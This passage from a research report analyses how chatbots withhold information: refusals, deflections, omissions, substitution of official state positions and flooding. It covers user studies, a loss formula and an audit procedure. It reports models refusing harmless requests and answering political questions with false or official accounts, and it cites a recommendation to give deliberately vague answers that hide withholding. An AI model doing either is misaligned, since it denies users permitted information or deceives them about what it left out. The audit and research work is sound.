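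*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to remove such material before training a model. The company blocked sites on lists of propaganda sources but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. Filtering by topic would catch copies that a list of sites misses, but it would also remove accurate reporting on the same subjects, including by Russian journalists who oppose the government. The model might then know less about those subjects in Russian.

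### Facts buried in a long answer

Flooding, in Roberts's sense, hides news among other material, and a single answer can do this too. Ahmed and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, it described their language, farming, music and festivals, and ended with a sentence about "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described surveillance, camps and forced indoctrination.

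Under the five-form classification, the Simplified answer is an omission because it never mentions the camps. If it had mentioned them only in its last sentence, it would not be an omission, but a reader who stopped after the part about festivals would learn just as little. Calling such an answer flooding would be confusing, because flooding here refers to where content comes from, and a model could bury a fact for other reasons. An auditor could instead record that the fact is present but buried.

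Existing measures don't capture a fact's prominence well. Noels and colleagues check only whether a description contains a point. Ahmed and colleagues score the tone of the whole answer, which would barely change if the same sentences appeared in a different order. A direct measure would record where the fact appears and how much of the answer concerns it. An experiment could move the same sentence from the beginning of an answer to the end and test how many readers remember it in each position.

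## Which forms users notice

Users are likely to notice refusals more often than omissions, which look like ordinary answers. But users who notice a refusal may not recognise it as control. They may take it for a technical fault, or blame an overcautious company for a restriction that a government required. Research on state censorship suggests that such misunderstandings are common, although little of it compares one form of control with another.

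### Awareness of censorship in China

Users can fail to notice even a very large censorship system. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes a representative survey of urban residents in China in which only half of the internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed, although it blocks some of the world's most popular websites.

People who produce news know much more about censorship than people who read the news. Journalists, academics and activists regularly deal with censors, often their own editor or boss, while ordinary users rarely do. In surveys from 2014 and 2015, few people reported losing a post or an account. Deletions of other people's posts still changed what they read, but most users don't notice the removal of a post they never saw. Roberts adds that many users who do run into a block may blame an internet error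 or a problem with their computer.

Users are more likely to notice a refusal than an omission. A chatbot's refusal goes directly to the person who asked, so it resembles having one's own post deleted. An omission is more like a post that disappears before most people have read it.

People can't report censorship they didn't notice, so surveys of their experiences miss it. Wang and Mark (2015) raise this problem in *Internet Censorship in China*, their large survey of Chinese users, noting that some people may not know censorship exists. Their question about the Great Firewall partly avoids the problem because the researchers already know the firewall exists and can count who is aware of it. Similarly, researchers need to know what information a chatbot withheld to measure how often users notice.

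### When noticing leads to anger

Many people in the Chinese surveys said they felt angry, not afraid, when a site removed one of their posts. In Roberts's online experiments, participants who experienced censorship were less likely to support government censorship afterwards. However, Roberts said in the interview with Farrell that visible censorship often also makes people more cautious, so a government has to weigh that benefit against the risk of a backlash.

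People can also react strongly to unannounced censorship if they can discover it. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied East Germany in 1989, when state television hid and distorted the news. The censored subject was the country's emigration crisis, according to the study's replication data record. Only some East Germans could receive West German television, which reported the crisis.

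The researchers combined 17,551 approval ratings from weekly surveys about East German state media with daily data on what West German news programmes covered. They then compared places with and without Western reception as the coverage changed. Viewers with access to the Western reports strongly disapproved of the censored news. A permanent difference between the regions, such as in wealth, could not easily explain a gap that depended on Western news coverage.

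The East German case is the best evidence on omission and substitution in state media. The broadcasts looked like ordinary news and contained no sign that anything was missing, so viewers needed a second source to find out. Someone who asks only one chatbot about an unfamiliar event is like an East German without Western television, while someone who also reads a newspaper may notice the contradiction. However, East Germans in 1989 had unusually strong reasons to care about the news, and most questions to a chatbot matter much less to the person asking.

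Gläßel and Paula also warn that people may see censorship where there is none. Careful news organisations leave out stories they cannot confirm, which makes them easy to accuse of hiding something. A chatbot that gives a short but honest answer could face the same accusation. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (Hakami, Feng and Carbunar, 2025) describes earlier research in which Americans often regarded content moderation as censorship and sometimes suspected platforms of trying to influence elections. The number of users who suspect control therefore cannot be taken as the number who have detected it.

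### When people accept censorship as normal

People may also notice censorship and not object. Roberts reports that Chinese citizens largely oppose censorship of their online communication but support government regulation of spam, pornography, rumours and false information. Their reaction to a removal therefore depends partly on whether they see it as censorship of their communication or as regulation of such material.

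Zirui Yang, a political scientist, argues that the Chinese government benefits from this uncertainty. According to PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, Yang proposes that when censors remove harmless material as well as political threats, people become desensitised, come to see censorship as a routine part of running the internet, and object less to both censorship and the government. Yang tests this with a large collection of online content and two survey experiments in China.

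Taking part in censorship may have a similar effect. PoliSciData's *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes* summarises another of Yang's studies, in which more than half of respondents said they had reported content online. Those who had done so were more likely to support the censorship system, but people who already supported it might report more. Yang therefore encouraged some participants to report simulated posts, and they expressed significantly more support afterwards.

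People who see information control as normal can still react to what they learn about it. *Knowing is disturbing* combines a survey experiment with 50 in-depth interviews in China. Participants who read revealing information about digital surveillance and censorship felt slightly more negative emotion and much less positive emotion. A survey that measured only anger would have missed most of this reaction.

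How censors act may matter as much as what they remove. A 2026 conference paper by Wenqing Cheng, summarised by snurb.info (2026), distinguishes direct notifications from shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly limits who sees a post. Reactions may depend on how much people trust algorithms and whether they think the government or the company is responsible. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) cites two studies suggesting that disguised repression can reduce public support for dissidents more effectively than open repression. It also lists the effect of visibility as a question for future research, so the literature on state censorship has no settled ranking of these forms that researchers could apply to chatbots.

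If Yang is right, users may notice a chatbot's refusal and still not recognise it as political. Chatbots also refuse to give dangerous instructions, and some refuse harmless requests, such as the questions about Nintendo's annual report that Moonshot's service blocked. A user who has received the same apology each time has little reason to suspect that a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is political. A company could weaken this effect by truthfully stating the reason for each refusal.

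### How people judge refusals and vague answers

The most detailed evidence on how people react to different forms of withholding comes from research on chatbot safety. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States eight chatbot exchanges each and collected 3,840 sets of ratings.

Each exchange began with a question that could be innocent or not. For example, a participant asked for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a book or as someone looking for material to offend people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

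- a *direct refusal*, which declines without elaborating
- an *explained refusal*, which declines and gives a reason
- a *redirection*, which declines and offers related information
- *partial compliance*, which seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete
- *full compliance*, which answers the question

The five-form classification counts direct refusals, explained refusals and redirections as refusals because they openly decline. It counts partial compliance as deflection or omission, depending on how much of the question is answered. Partial compliance leaves out information without any notice that something is missing. In one example, a response about a chemical process explains only that such processes involve several reactions at varying temperatures.

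Participants rated every response on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows average scores, calculated from the effects Zheng and colleagues report. For compliance, which is how far the chatbot seemed to do what the participant asked, it shows the difference from the score for a full answer.

| Response | Perceived compliance | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | – | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
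| Partial compliance | −1.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | −3.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Explained refusal | −3.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | −4.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Participants disliked direct refusals most. Partial compliance raised their frustration less than half as much, and they found it considerably more helpful than any of the refusals. They noticed that it fell short of a full answer, but perceived compliance dropped only about a third as much as it did for a direct refusal.

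The participants' rating most relevant to information control was how transparent the chatbot seemed about what it had decided to disclose. They rated a deliberately vague answer about as transparent as a refusal that stated its reason, and much more transparent than a refusal that gave none, even though only the vague answer concealed that the chatbot was withholding something. Their impressions were evidently a poor guide to how open the response was.

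Users can also dislike a response without recognising it as control. The survey did not ask participants why they thought the chatbot had withheld something, or who they thought had decided that it should. Participants who gave a refusal the lowest score may have blamed a fault, a safety rule or a censor, while those satisfied with a vague answer may have missed the omission, or noticed it and not minded.

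The study probably makes vague answers look easier to notice than they are in ordinary use. Participants rated how fully the chatbot had complied after every exchange, so they had reason to watch for gaps. Many of the questions were also about familiar subjects, such as the benefits of a balanced diet, where most people can tell when an answer lacks detail. A user who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo cannot tell what an answer about him leaves out.

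The kind of response also explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while their assigned motive explained almost none. Zheng and colleagues conclude that what models do shapes what people think models should do. That would resemble normalisation, but the ratings could equally mean that people approve of getting an answer. A test for normalisation would need to measure whether the same people became more accepting of refusals after receiving them repeatedly.

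Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. This makes some sense for questions about chemistry but would be a problem for political history. A developer trying to increase user satisfaction could replace refusals with vague answers, making users less likely to realise that they were missing something.

Training did not seem to encourage partial compliance in 2025. The reward models in the study, which score possible answers during training, often ranked it lowest, and the nine chatbot models tested used it less than the other ways of withholding. These results are for safety requests in English. By contrast, in the tests by Liu and colleagues, almost a quarter of Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese were partial.

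### Does any reply make suppression less obvious?

Pan and Xu argue that people may find a model's censorship harder to recognise than a blocked website or a removed post, because the model usually gives some reply, even if only an apology. Such censorship could then shape people's views without their knowledge.

"Forms of Information Control in Language Models" gives an example in which DeepSeek refused a request for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who received that refusal would have no obvious reason to suspect it was political.

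"Forms of Information Control in Language Models" also predicts that the effect will depend on who is asking. People who already know about a sensitive event may ask about it mainly to test the chatbot, and they will recognise a bad answer but learn little from a good one. People who know less ask because they want the facts, and a false answer can mislead them. This fits the evidence from East Germany, where viewers needed other information to see through the news.

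Pan and Xu did not measure this, because they studied what models wrote and not how people reacted. The argument is convincing for false and incomplete answers, but less so for refusals. Roberts's evidence suggests that older censorship was often harder to notice than a refusal, since readers did not miss posts they had never seen and could mistake a blocked page for a technical fault. A user who reads "I can't discuss this topic" can at least tell that the chatbot is avoiding the topic.

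Pan and Xu also cite research showing that biased AI can influence political decisions. A study has to measure whether people noticed the bias as well as whether it influenced them, because someone might be persuaded by a slanted answer without detecting the slant, or detect it and still find the argument convincing.

Interviews also cannot establish which forms users notice. Hakami and colleagues surveyed 384 people and interviewed 30 who had experienced censorship and false information in countries including China, Iran, Venezuela and the United States. More than 79% of survey respondents agreed that censorship makes information harder to verify. Interviewees described "information cocoons", closed environments where the people affected cannot see the manipulation. Anyone who can describe such a cocoon has already noticed it, so these accounts are mostly beliefs about what other people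 fail to see.

### A tentative ranking

None of these studies compares how readily people notice a refusal, a deflection, an omission and a substitution on the same subject. The ranking below, from most to least noticeable, therefore relies on indirect evidence.

| Form | What could alert the user | Confidence in its position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The response openly declines | Fairly high |
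| Deflection | The reply does not match the question | Moderate |
| Substitution | A claim conflicts with something the user knows or reads elsewhere | Low |
| Omission | The user already knows the missing fact or finds it elsewhere | Low |

The ratings collected by Zheng and colleagues support ranking refusal as the most noticeable form, since people saw a much larger gap between a refusal and a full answer than between a vague answer and a full one. Retractions are probably the most noticeable refusals, because the user watches the answer disappear. But no study here measured how users react to them, and a user who looks away while the answer is on screen would see only a stock refusal.

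Deflection is the next most noticeable form because users can compare the reply with their question. They can see that a question about one writer produced an answer about another without knowing anything about the subject. Vaguer deflections are harder to spot. Even Frank's coders, who were looking for evasion, agreed less about it than about any other label. The partial compliance responses contain elements of both deflection and omission, so they don't help to separate the two.

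The order of the last two is close to a guess. A substitution makes a claim that can contradict other information, and users may also recognize an official account by its tone, for example if it reminds them to obey the law. An omission makes no false claim, so it can be consistent with everything the user already knows. Talgatova describes a similar problem with China's public database of court judgments, from which officials have selectively deleted criminal cases. A reader could not tell from the remaining judgments which ones are gone. But a thin answer may prompt the user to ask another question, while a confident falsehood may satisfy them completely.

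Flooding is not in the ranking because users cannot identify it from an answer alone.

The ranking concerns whether users notice a problem with the answer, and the order could be different for recognising political control. An apology may look like an ordinary safety rule, while an answer that calls a dissident a tool of hostile foreign forces sounds like a government statement. Informed users might therefore recognise substitution more easily than any other form, while uninformed users hardly notice it. Even people who recognise control may not look elsewhere for information. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) found that free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead people in China to seek out politically sensitive information.

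### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could test the ranking by having participants ask a chatbot the same question and varying only the form of the response. The question would be about a real event that few participants know about, such as a protest in a small country. The researchers would write a full answer first, then derive a refusal, a deflection, an omission and a substitution from it. All the responses except the refusal should be about the same length and equally fluent, since a short or clumsy answer might arouse suspicion for other reasons.

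Each participant should see only one altered response before answering questions about it, because someone who has just been asked "Did the chatbot leave anything out?" will read the next answer differently. The survey should start with an open question about the answer, then ask whether anything seemed wrong or missing, and then ask who or what might be responsible. This order would let the researchers measure separately whether participants notice a gap and whether they suspect control. The researchers could also record whether participants asked a follow-up question before the survey began.

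Another group should receive a short, honest answer, to show how often people suspect a problem when there is none. Suppose 40% of the people who receive the answer with the omission think something is missing, but so do 35% of those who receive the honest answer. The omission then raised suspicion by only 5 percentage points, and most of the people who seemed to detect it would probably have been suspicious anyway.

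Half of the participants in each group could first read a brief news report containing the key fact, much as some East Germans had access to Western television. If outside information exposes omissions and substitutions, the report should greatly increase how often people notice them but make little difference to refusals. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between a form that 20% of people notice and one that 30% notice, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group.

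The same design could test warnings by first showing some participants a notice that the chatbot may restrict political information. The warning would be useful if it helped them identify the altered answers, but not if it made them equally suspicious of the honest ones.

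## Which forms reduce access to information most

How much a response reduces a user's access to information depends on how much it withholds and whether the user finds the missing information elsewhere. To find it, the user has to notice the omission and then search for the information, and the search may fail.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula combines these:

loss per affected question = m × (1 − d × a × r)

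Here m is the share of key facts missing from the response. The probability that the user notices a problem is d. A user who notices looks elsewhere with probability a, and a user who looks finds the facts with probability r. The product of d, a and r is the chance that the user recovers the missing facts. An auditor can estimate m from the reference list used to label responses. If a response contains one of the three facts on the list, m is two thirds.

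The values in the table are invented. In every row, 40% of the users who notice a problem look elsewhere (a = 0.4), and 90% of those find the facts (r = 0.9).

| Form | m | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.95 | 0.658 |
| Deflection | 1 | 0.7 | 0.748 |
| Substitution | 1 | 0.2 | 0.928 |
| Omission | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.482 |

About 34 of 100 users who receive a refusal eventually get the answer. A substitution withholds just as much information, but only about 7 of 100 users recover the facts, because so few notice a problem.

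The omission causes the smallest loss here because the user still gets half of the facts. Hardly anyone recovers the other half, so the loss is 0.964 × m, where m is the share of facts withheld. This exceeds the refusal's loss of 0.658 once m is above about 0.68. By these figures, a user loses more information from an answer that leaves out three of four key facts than from an open refusal.

The table has no row for flooding because flooding usually causes an omission or a substitution in a single answer. It can also reduce r, since the pages a user finds in a later search may repeat the same material.

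The total loss also depends on how often each form occurs. In Pan and Xu's tests, DeepSeek refused about 36% of questions and answered about 22% completely inaccurately. If every inaccurate answer were a substitution, then under the invented values, refusals would lose about 24 answers per 100 questions and substitutions about 20. The two losses are close even though refusals were much more common.

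The difference between how much refusal and substitution reduce access depends entirely on whether users look for the information elsewhere. If nobody did, users would get none of the withheld information in either case, and it would not matter that they can see a refusal.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula understates the harm of substitution because it treats a false belief as if it were ignorance. A refusal and a false answer withhold the same facts, but a person may also believe the false answer and repeat it to others.

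It also covers only the questions people ask. A person who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, so that loss of access will not show up in any response.

Some of its simplifications matter less. It weights every fact on the reference list equally, and it assumes that people who notice nothing never look elsewhere, although some users check every important answer. It also uses the same a for every form, although a person who takes a refusal for a technical fault might try again later, while one who recognises censorship might search harder.

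### Free access to blocked news

The best evidence on whether people look elsewhere comes from an experiment by Chen and Yang. In November 2015, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, about 18% of whom already used software to get around the Great Firewall. They randomly assigned two thirds of the others to receive 18 months of free access to blocked websites through a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

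Only 53% of the students given only the tool activated it, even after six reminders. The students had probably seen the messages, because 86% of those who won a free video subscription, sent the same way, activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang think this happened mainly because students underestimated what they were missing. Before the experiment, students who already used such tools expected to learn more from foreign news than the other students did. Failure to notice censorship cannot be the explanation, since fewer than 1% of the students said they were unaware of it. Fear is also unlikely, because many students later read sensitive news when they had a reason to.

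The researchers tested this by encouraging some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed. The newsletters had little effect on reading. The researchers then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for correct answers, which students could find through the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Average reading time on the site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments ended, students who had received both the tool and the encouragement still read it for 4.4 minutes a week more than those who had received only the tool. At the end of the study, 23% of the students who had received both paid to keep their access.

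Reading the news also taught students about censored events. Those who received both the tool and the encouragement correctly answered an average of 0.9 more of the seven questions on these events than the other students did. They did no better on events that the Chinese media had covered.

In an article from the American Economic Association, Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look", but the newsletters did that and had little effect until the quizzes gave students a reason to visit the site. A chatbot that declines a question and names a better source may therefore help fewer users than its developer expects. A direct link to the relevant page might work better because the user has already asked for that information.

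The 5% figure describes how many students made a habit of reading foreign news. It is not an estimate for chatbots, because a person who asks a chatbot about a protest already wants to know about it. The students also attended selective universities, one of them among the best in China. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that people will search for information just because they know about censorship and can easily avoid it.

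### The sudden block of Instagram

People reacted very differently when they lost something they used every day. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Researchers sampled about 419,000 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone posting from there after the block needed a VPN or a similar tool. The average number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier number.

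Some of the people who stayed on Instagram may already have had a VPN, but many others got one because of the block. One VPN app went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in one day. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests that habit and friendships motivated them.

Nearly every user must have noticed the block, so d was close to 1 and a × r was about 0.53, compared with 0.36 in the worked example. This estimate is rough because people who tag their location may not be typical, and some of those who stayed did not have to search for a tool.

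The block also increased access to other censored material, which the government presumably did not want, because people who used a VPN to reach Instagram could reach other blocked sites too. On the day of the block, the rate at which people in China opened Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. These new users at first followed mostly entertainment and sport accounts, but within days some of the users were discussing politics in Hong Kong. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese Wikipedia, including pages about the 1989 killings, also rose sharply. The researchers call this a gateway effect, and expect it when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace, and people are unlikely to be punished for getting around the block.

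Refusing routine work might disrupt users as much as losing Instagram did, though refusing a political question rarely does. When Moonshot's service blocked questions about Nintendo's annual report, for example, a financial analyst would have had good reason to try another chatbot, and might then have found that it also answered questions about Tiananmen. Needless refusals could therefore make political refusals less effective, although nobody seems to have tested this on chatbot users.

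Visible censorship also attracted interest among the students in Beijing, on a smaller scale. In April 2016 the government blocked *The Economist* after it criticised Chinese leaders. Some of the students with access noticed the block and then spent significantly more time on the magazine's site. They already had the tool, so satisfying their curiosity took almost no effort.

### Evading censorship to check a claim

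Hakami and colleagues asked more directly about looking elsewhere for information. They asked respondents how strongly the worst censorship they had experienced affected them and how often they had evaded censorship to verify information. The researchers analysed 384 of the 548 responses, excluding people who did not consent, gave no answers or inconsistent ones, or had never experienced censorship.

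| Impact of censorship | Often or always evaded it | Never or rarely evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| None or slight | 7% | 70% |
| Significant or extreme | 44% | 27% |

People may search harder when censorship affects them more. The causation could also be reversed, because people who often get around censorship see what it hides and may therefore rate its impact as greater.

The 44% happens to be close to the invented value of 0.4 for a, but it is the share of people who say they often evade censorship, not the share of occasions on which they do. Most respondents were students at one American university, and many had left the country where they experienced censorship. Half had experienced it in the United States, and these respondents often meant moderation by social media companies. A person living in Iran or China may have fewer chances to evade censorship and more to fear from trying.

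### Whether the search succeeds

Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can often open another one in seconds. This is much easier than finding a VPN, so r and probably a should be higher for chatbots than for blocked websites. Liu and colleagues also found that rewording the request overcame many refusals, so these refusals are friction in Roberts's sense and not a complete barrier.

Users in mainland China have fewer alternatives. Pan and Xu note that the government began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023. Users without a VPN can still switch between Chinese chatbots, which may help because some chatbots' filters block far more questions than others. But a chatbot that refuses less may give the official account more often, so switching could replace a noticeable refusal with a substitution that the user would not notice.

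A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's false claim if both were trained on the same state media articles, and the user will probably take the repetition as confirmation. An interviewee in Hakami and colleagues' study described a similar problem in Iran, where people who see the same false report in three or four places are more likely to believe it without checking further.

Other interviewees described searches that led to worse sources. One from Turkey said that people who lose access to legitimate news become desperate and turn to outlets that are often unreliable. Another, from Ghana, described a blogger who claimed to have access to the *New York Times* but had altered much of what he passed on to attract readers. People who found answers this way may have thought their searches had succeeded, but r in the formula counts only those who find the actual facts.

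Searching may be least reliable for people under heavy censorship, who need it most. In the survey, 62% of those who had experienced heavy censorship said they often or always came across false information, compared with 19% of those who had experienced light censorship. These figures are self-reported, so they leave out the false stories that respondents believed.

### Facts people find by chance

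People learn a lot without setting out to, and China's block of Chinese-language Wikipedia made it possible to measure some of this learning. The government blocked the whole site on the afternoon of 19 May 2015. Page views fell by more than a third between the hour before the block and the hour after it, and most of the lost views must have come from mainland China.

Researchers divided these lost views into those of pages that readers had sought out and those that came from browsing links on Wikipedia's homepage, which features different articles each day. They compared the views of every page reachable through these links just before the block with its views at the same time a day earlier. The article on the American one-dollar coin, for example, went from about 10 views an hour to 150 when the homepage featured it. They then used views after the block to subtract those from readers outside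 the mainland, who could still open the site.

By this estimate, about 42% of the lost views came from the homepage. When mainland readers looked something up deliberately, it was more often entertainment or science, while the homepage more often led them to politics, history and other countries. The estimate comes from a single day and depends on what Wikipedia featured then. However, it probably undercounts chance discoveries, because the researchers counted readers who followed a link from a blog as having looked for the page deliberately.

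After the block, readers who wanted to know about a Japanese film could look it up on Baidu Baike, but those who would have come across an article on a foreign revolution had no reason to search for it because they did not know what they had missed.

Chatbots offer fewer chances of this kind because they mostly answer what the user asks, but they often add related facts. Someone planning a visit to Tiananmen Square might learn from a chatbot's answer that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. If the answer gives only opening hours and directions, an auditor would not label it an omission, because a reference list for a question about visiting the square would not include the killings. The formula would record no loss either. If a model systematically leaves out such facts, its users may never learn enough to ask the questions that an audit would test.

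Other people make up for only some of this. Chen and Yang found that when a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate without access was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. They suggest that the effect is not larger partly because uninformed students "do not know what and when to ask", so an informed friend has to raise the subject. Students who had access before the experiment also tended to room together, so the news often reached people who could have read it themselves. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship could survive even if many more people gained free access, because so few would use it to read the news and pass it on.

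### Who loses most

The same response deprives some people of much more information than it does others. In the Beijing experiment, uncensored news increased knowledge most among students who came from rural or inland areas, had poorer or less educated parents, had not recently travelled abroad, or knew least at the start. They had fewer other ways to learn about censored events, so censorship had probably kept more from them.

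They were also less likely to seek out the information. Among students who received only the tool, those who actively used it tended to have better English, more experience abroad and richer families. The students who had bought a similar tool before the experiment were also richer, and their families had better political connections. The students who stood to gain most from free access therefore did not use it until the researchers encouraged them to.

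Someone who knows little about a subject is less likely to notice a false answer about it. Suppose an informed user has a 60% chance of noticing a substitution and an uninformed user has a 5% chance. With a and r unchanged, the loss is 0.784 for the informed user and 0.982 for the uninformed one. The real difference is probably larger, because the informed user may already know some of the withheld facts, and the formula treats them all as lost.

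Language matters in a similar way. Models often give the official account in Chinese or Russian and a more accurate one in English. Someone who also reads English can ask again in English and compare the answers. But someone who reads only Chinese might try several models, including American ones, and get a more favourable account of the Chinese government from each than it would give in English.

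People who depend on a single service have even fewer options. Their employer may allow only one chatbot, or their government may block the others. They may be using a chatbot built into another product, without knowing which model it runs on or that a different one would answer. If this reduces their chance of a successful search from 90% to 20%, the loss from an open refusal rises from 0.658 to 0.924. That is almost as large as the loss from a substitution for a user with good alternatives, even though people who depend on one service can see that an answer is missing.

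## How to audit each form

An audit has to show that a model withholds information systematically, not just on one badly chosen question. The following procedure would give comparable results for all five forms.

1. Choose topics from records of censorship, such as archives of deleted posts, lists of blocked web pages and human rights reports. Pick them at random or by a rule written in advance.
2. Write matched versions of each request, for example about different countries.
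3. Add harmless controls, such as requests about book drives or obscure poets, to check whether the model is cautious or ignorant in general.
4. Ask in several languages, including one that people speak in the country concerned, and have native speakers check the translations.
5. Send the same requests through the public app and through the API.
6. Repeat each request at least five times, each time in a new conversation.
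7. Record the date, exact model version, settings, account type and location, along with everything that appears on the screen, including error messages and text that later disappears.

### Choosing topics and controls

An auditor who picks questions because a model fails them will get a misleading failure rate. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write 960 questions on 12 subjects censored in China, then kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. This suited their purpose, which was to compare ways of getting accurate answers out of censored models. But Qwen's failure rate on those 100 questions would exaggerate how often it fails in general. Using them to compare Qwen with another company's model would also be unfair, because nobody looked for questions that the other model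 failed.

The Oversight Board counted a place as restrictive if it enforces laws against criticising the authorities. Other researchers can check this rule and apply it to more countries.

A good way to write matched prompts is to change only the names of the cities and the government, as Liu and colleagues did. The foreign version of a question can still be a poor control, because CEIAS found that some Chinese models recite official Chinese positions in answers about other countries. If that happens, the two answers will look similar and the audit will understate the problem. A fictional place or a non-political subject can serve as a second control.

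Auditors can easily discard error messages that may be signs of filtering. Frank could not use the results from eight of 46 models because their APIs returned too many errors, and suspected that a filter had caused some of the errors from Alibaba's Qwen models. Leaving out such a model could exclude one of the most restricted. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting blocks from a company's content review as refusals. The Oversight Board lost 476 of 14,000 responses to errors, but checked the error types and found only network and capacity problems.

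### The app and the API

Researchers mostly use APIs because software can send thousands of requests through them cheaply, but most of the public uses apps and websites. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both the API and the chatbot interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The prompts came from nine tests of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge, and of problems such as social bias and flattery. On average, answers through the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher. Repeated attempts at the same question through the API also gave the same result 2.1 percentage points more often.

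None of these tests concerned censorship, so the gap for political questions could be smaller or much larger. It could be very large if a company filters its app but not its API.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the API imitate the app by adding the hidden instructions that each chatbot reportedly uses and changing the settings for randomness and reasoning. These changes sometimes affected the results but did not reliably close the gap between the API and the app.

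Auditors could copy several of the study's controls. The team opened new accounts, turned off memory, and started every question in a new chat. It submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two submissions could not explain a difference in the answers. To stay within the companies' limits, it sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, 400 prompts with five attempts each would take about 40 hours.

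The team also turned off web search wherever it could. An auditor should run the prompts both with and without search to see how much search changes the answers.

An auditor should send all versions of a matched prompt on the same day and in random order. Otherwise, a model update halfway through could look like a difference between countries. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies make many updates silently, so a named model can change during a study. Recording the model's name is therefore not enough to identify what the auditor tested.

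### A measure for each form

| Form | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Share of responses that decline, with separate counts for errors, stock denials, refusals in the model's own words and retractions | Answers that withhold facts without declining; retractions, if the auditor saves only the final text |
| Deflection | Non-help rate: refusals and deflections as a share of all responses | Facts missing from responses that do answer; borderline cases, because people disagree about what is evasive |
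| Omission | Share of the reference facts present in responses that answer, compared with matched topics | Facts that nobody put on the list; facts that are present but buried |
| Substitution | Share of answers with a false claim, and share that state an official position as fact, both compared with matched topics | Slant that comes only from the choice of true facts; falsehoods that the auditor also believes |
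| Flooding | State media's share of the training text or search results, and the change in answers when the auditor changes the sources | State text copied to other sites; training data that companies keep private; whether anyone intended the effect |

An auditor can measure both omission and substitution in a single reading of each answer. Casademunt and colleagues gave a judge model a list of facts for each question and had it mark each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. If an answer mentions four of ten listed facts, leaves out five and contradicts one, it contains 40% of the facts and is wrong about 10%. The auditor should exclude refusals from this calculation, because they would count as omitting everything, but should report how many there were. An auditor without a list of facts can compare models with each other, as Noels and colleagues did.

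An answer can adopt an official position without contradicting any fact on the list, so substitution needs a second measure. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, calculates the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Under the five-form classification, this measures substitution, although CAISI describes it as a measure of censorship.

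The auditor should make similar lists for other governments. If a model agrees with a quarter of the Chinese government's talking points and a quarter of the French government's, it may simply rely heavily on official sources. The lists also need version numbers. CAISI added questions after an earlier report on DeepSeek and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

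To test for flooding, the auditor has to change the sources and see whether the answers change. Through an API, the auditor can supply ten articles with each question and vary how many come from state media. Suppose the official claim appears in 10% of answers when none of the articles are from state media, 35% when five are, and 80% when all ten are. In that case, the answers depend on how much state material the model is given. If the claim appears in 80% of answers regardless of the mix, the model probably learned it in training. In an app, the auditor usually can't choose the sources, but can count how many of the cited pages come from state outlets or copy their text.

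### How many prompts are enough

Frank first screened models with eight prompts on subjects sensitive in China and eight parallel prompts. With so few prompts, one changed answer moves a restriction rate by 12.5 percentage points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to restrict the Chinese subjects 88 points more often than the parallel ones, but when Frank used 32 prompts of each kind, the gap was only 9 points. The gap fell from 75 points to −3 for one version of DeepSeek V3 and rose from −50 to +74 for Baidu's ERNIE.

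In the larger screen, 29 of the 38 models with usable results had gaps within 10 points of zero. Only four had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Amazon's Nova, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Nova was the only Western model of the four.

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

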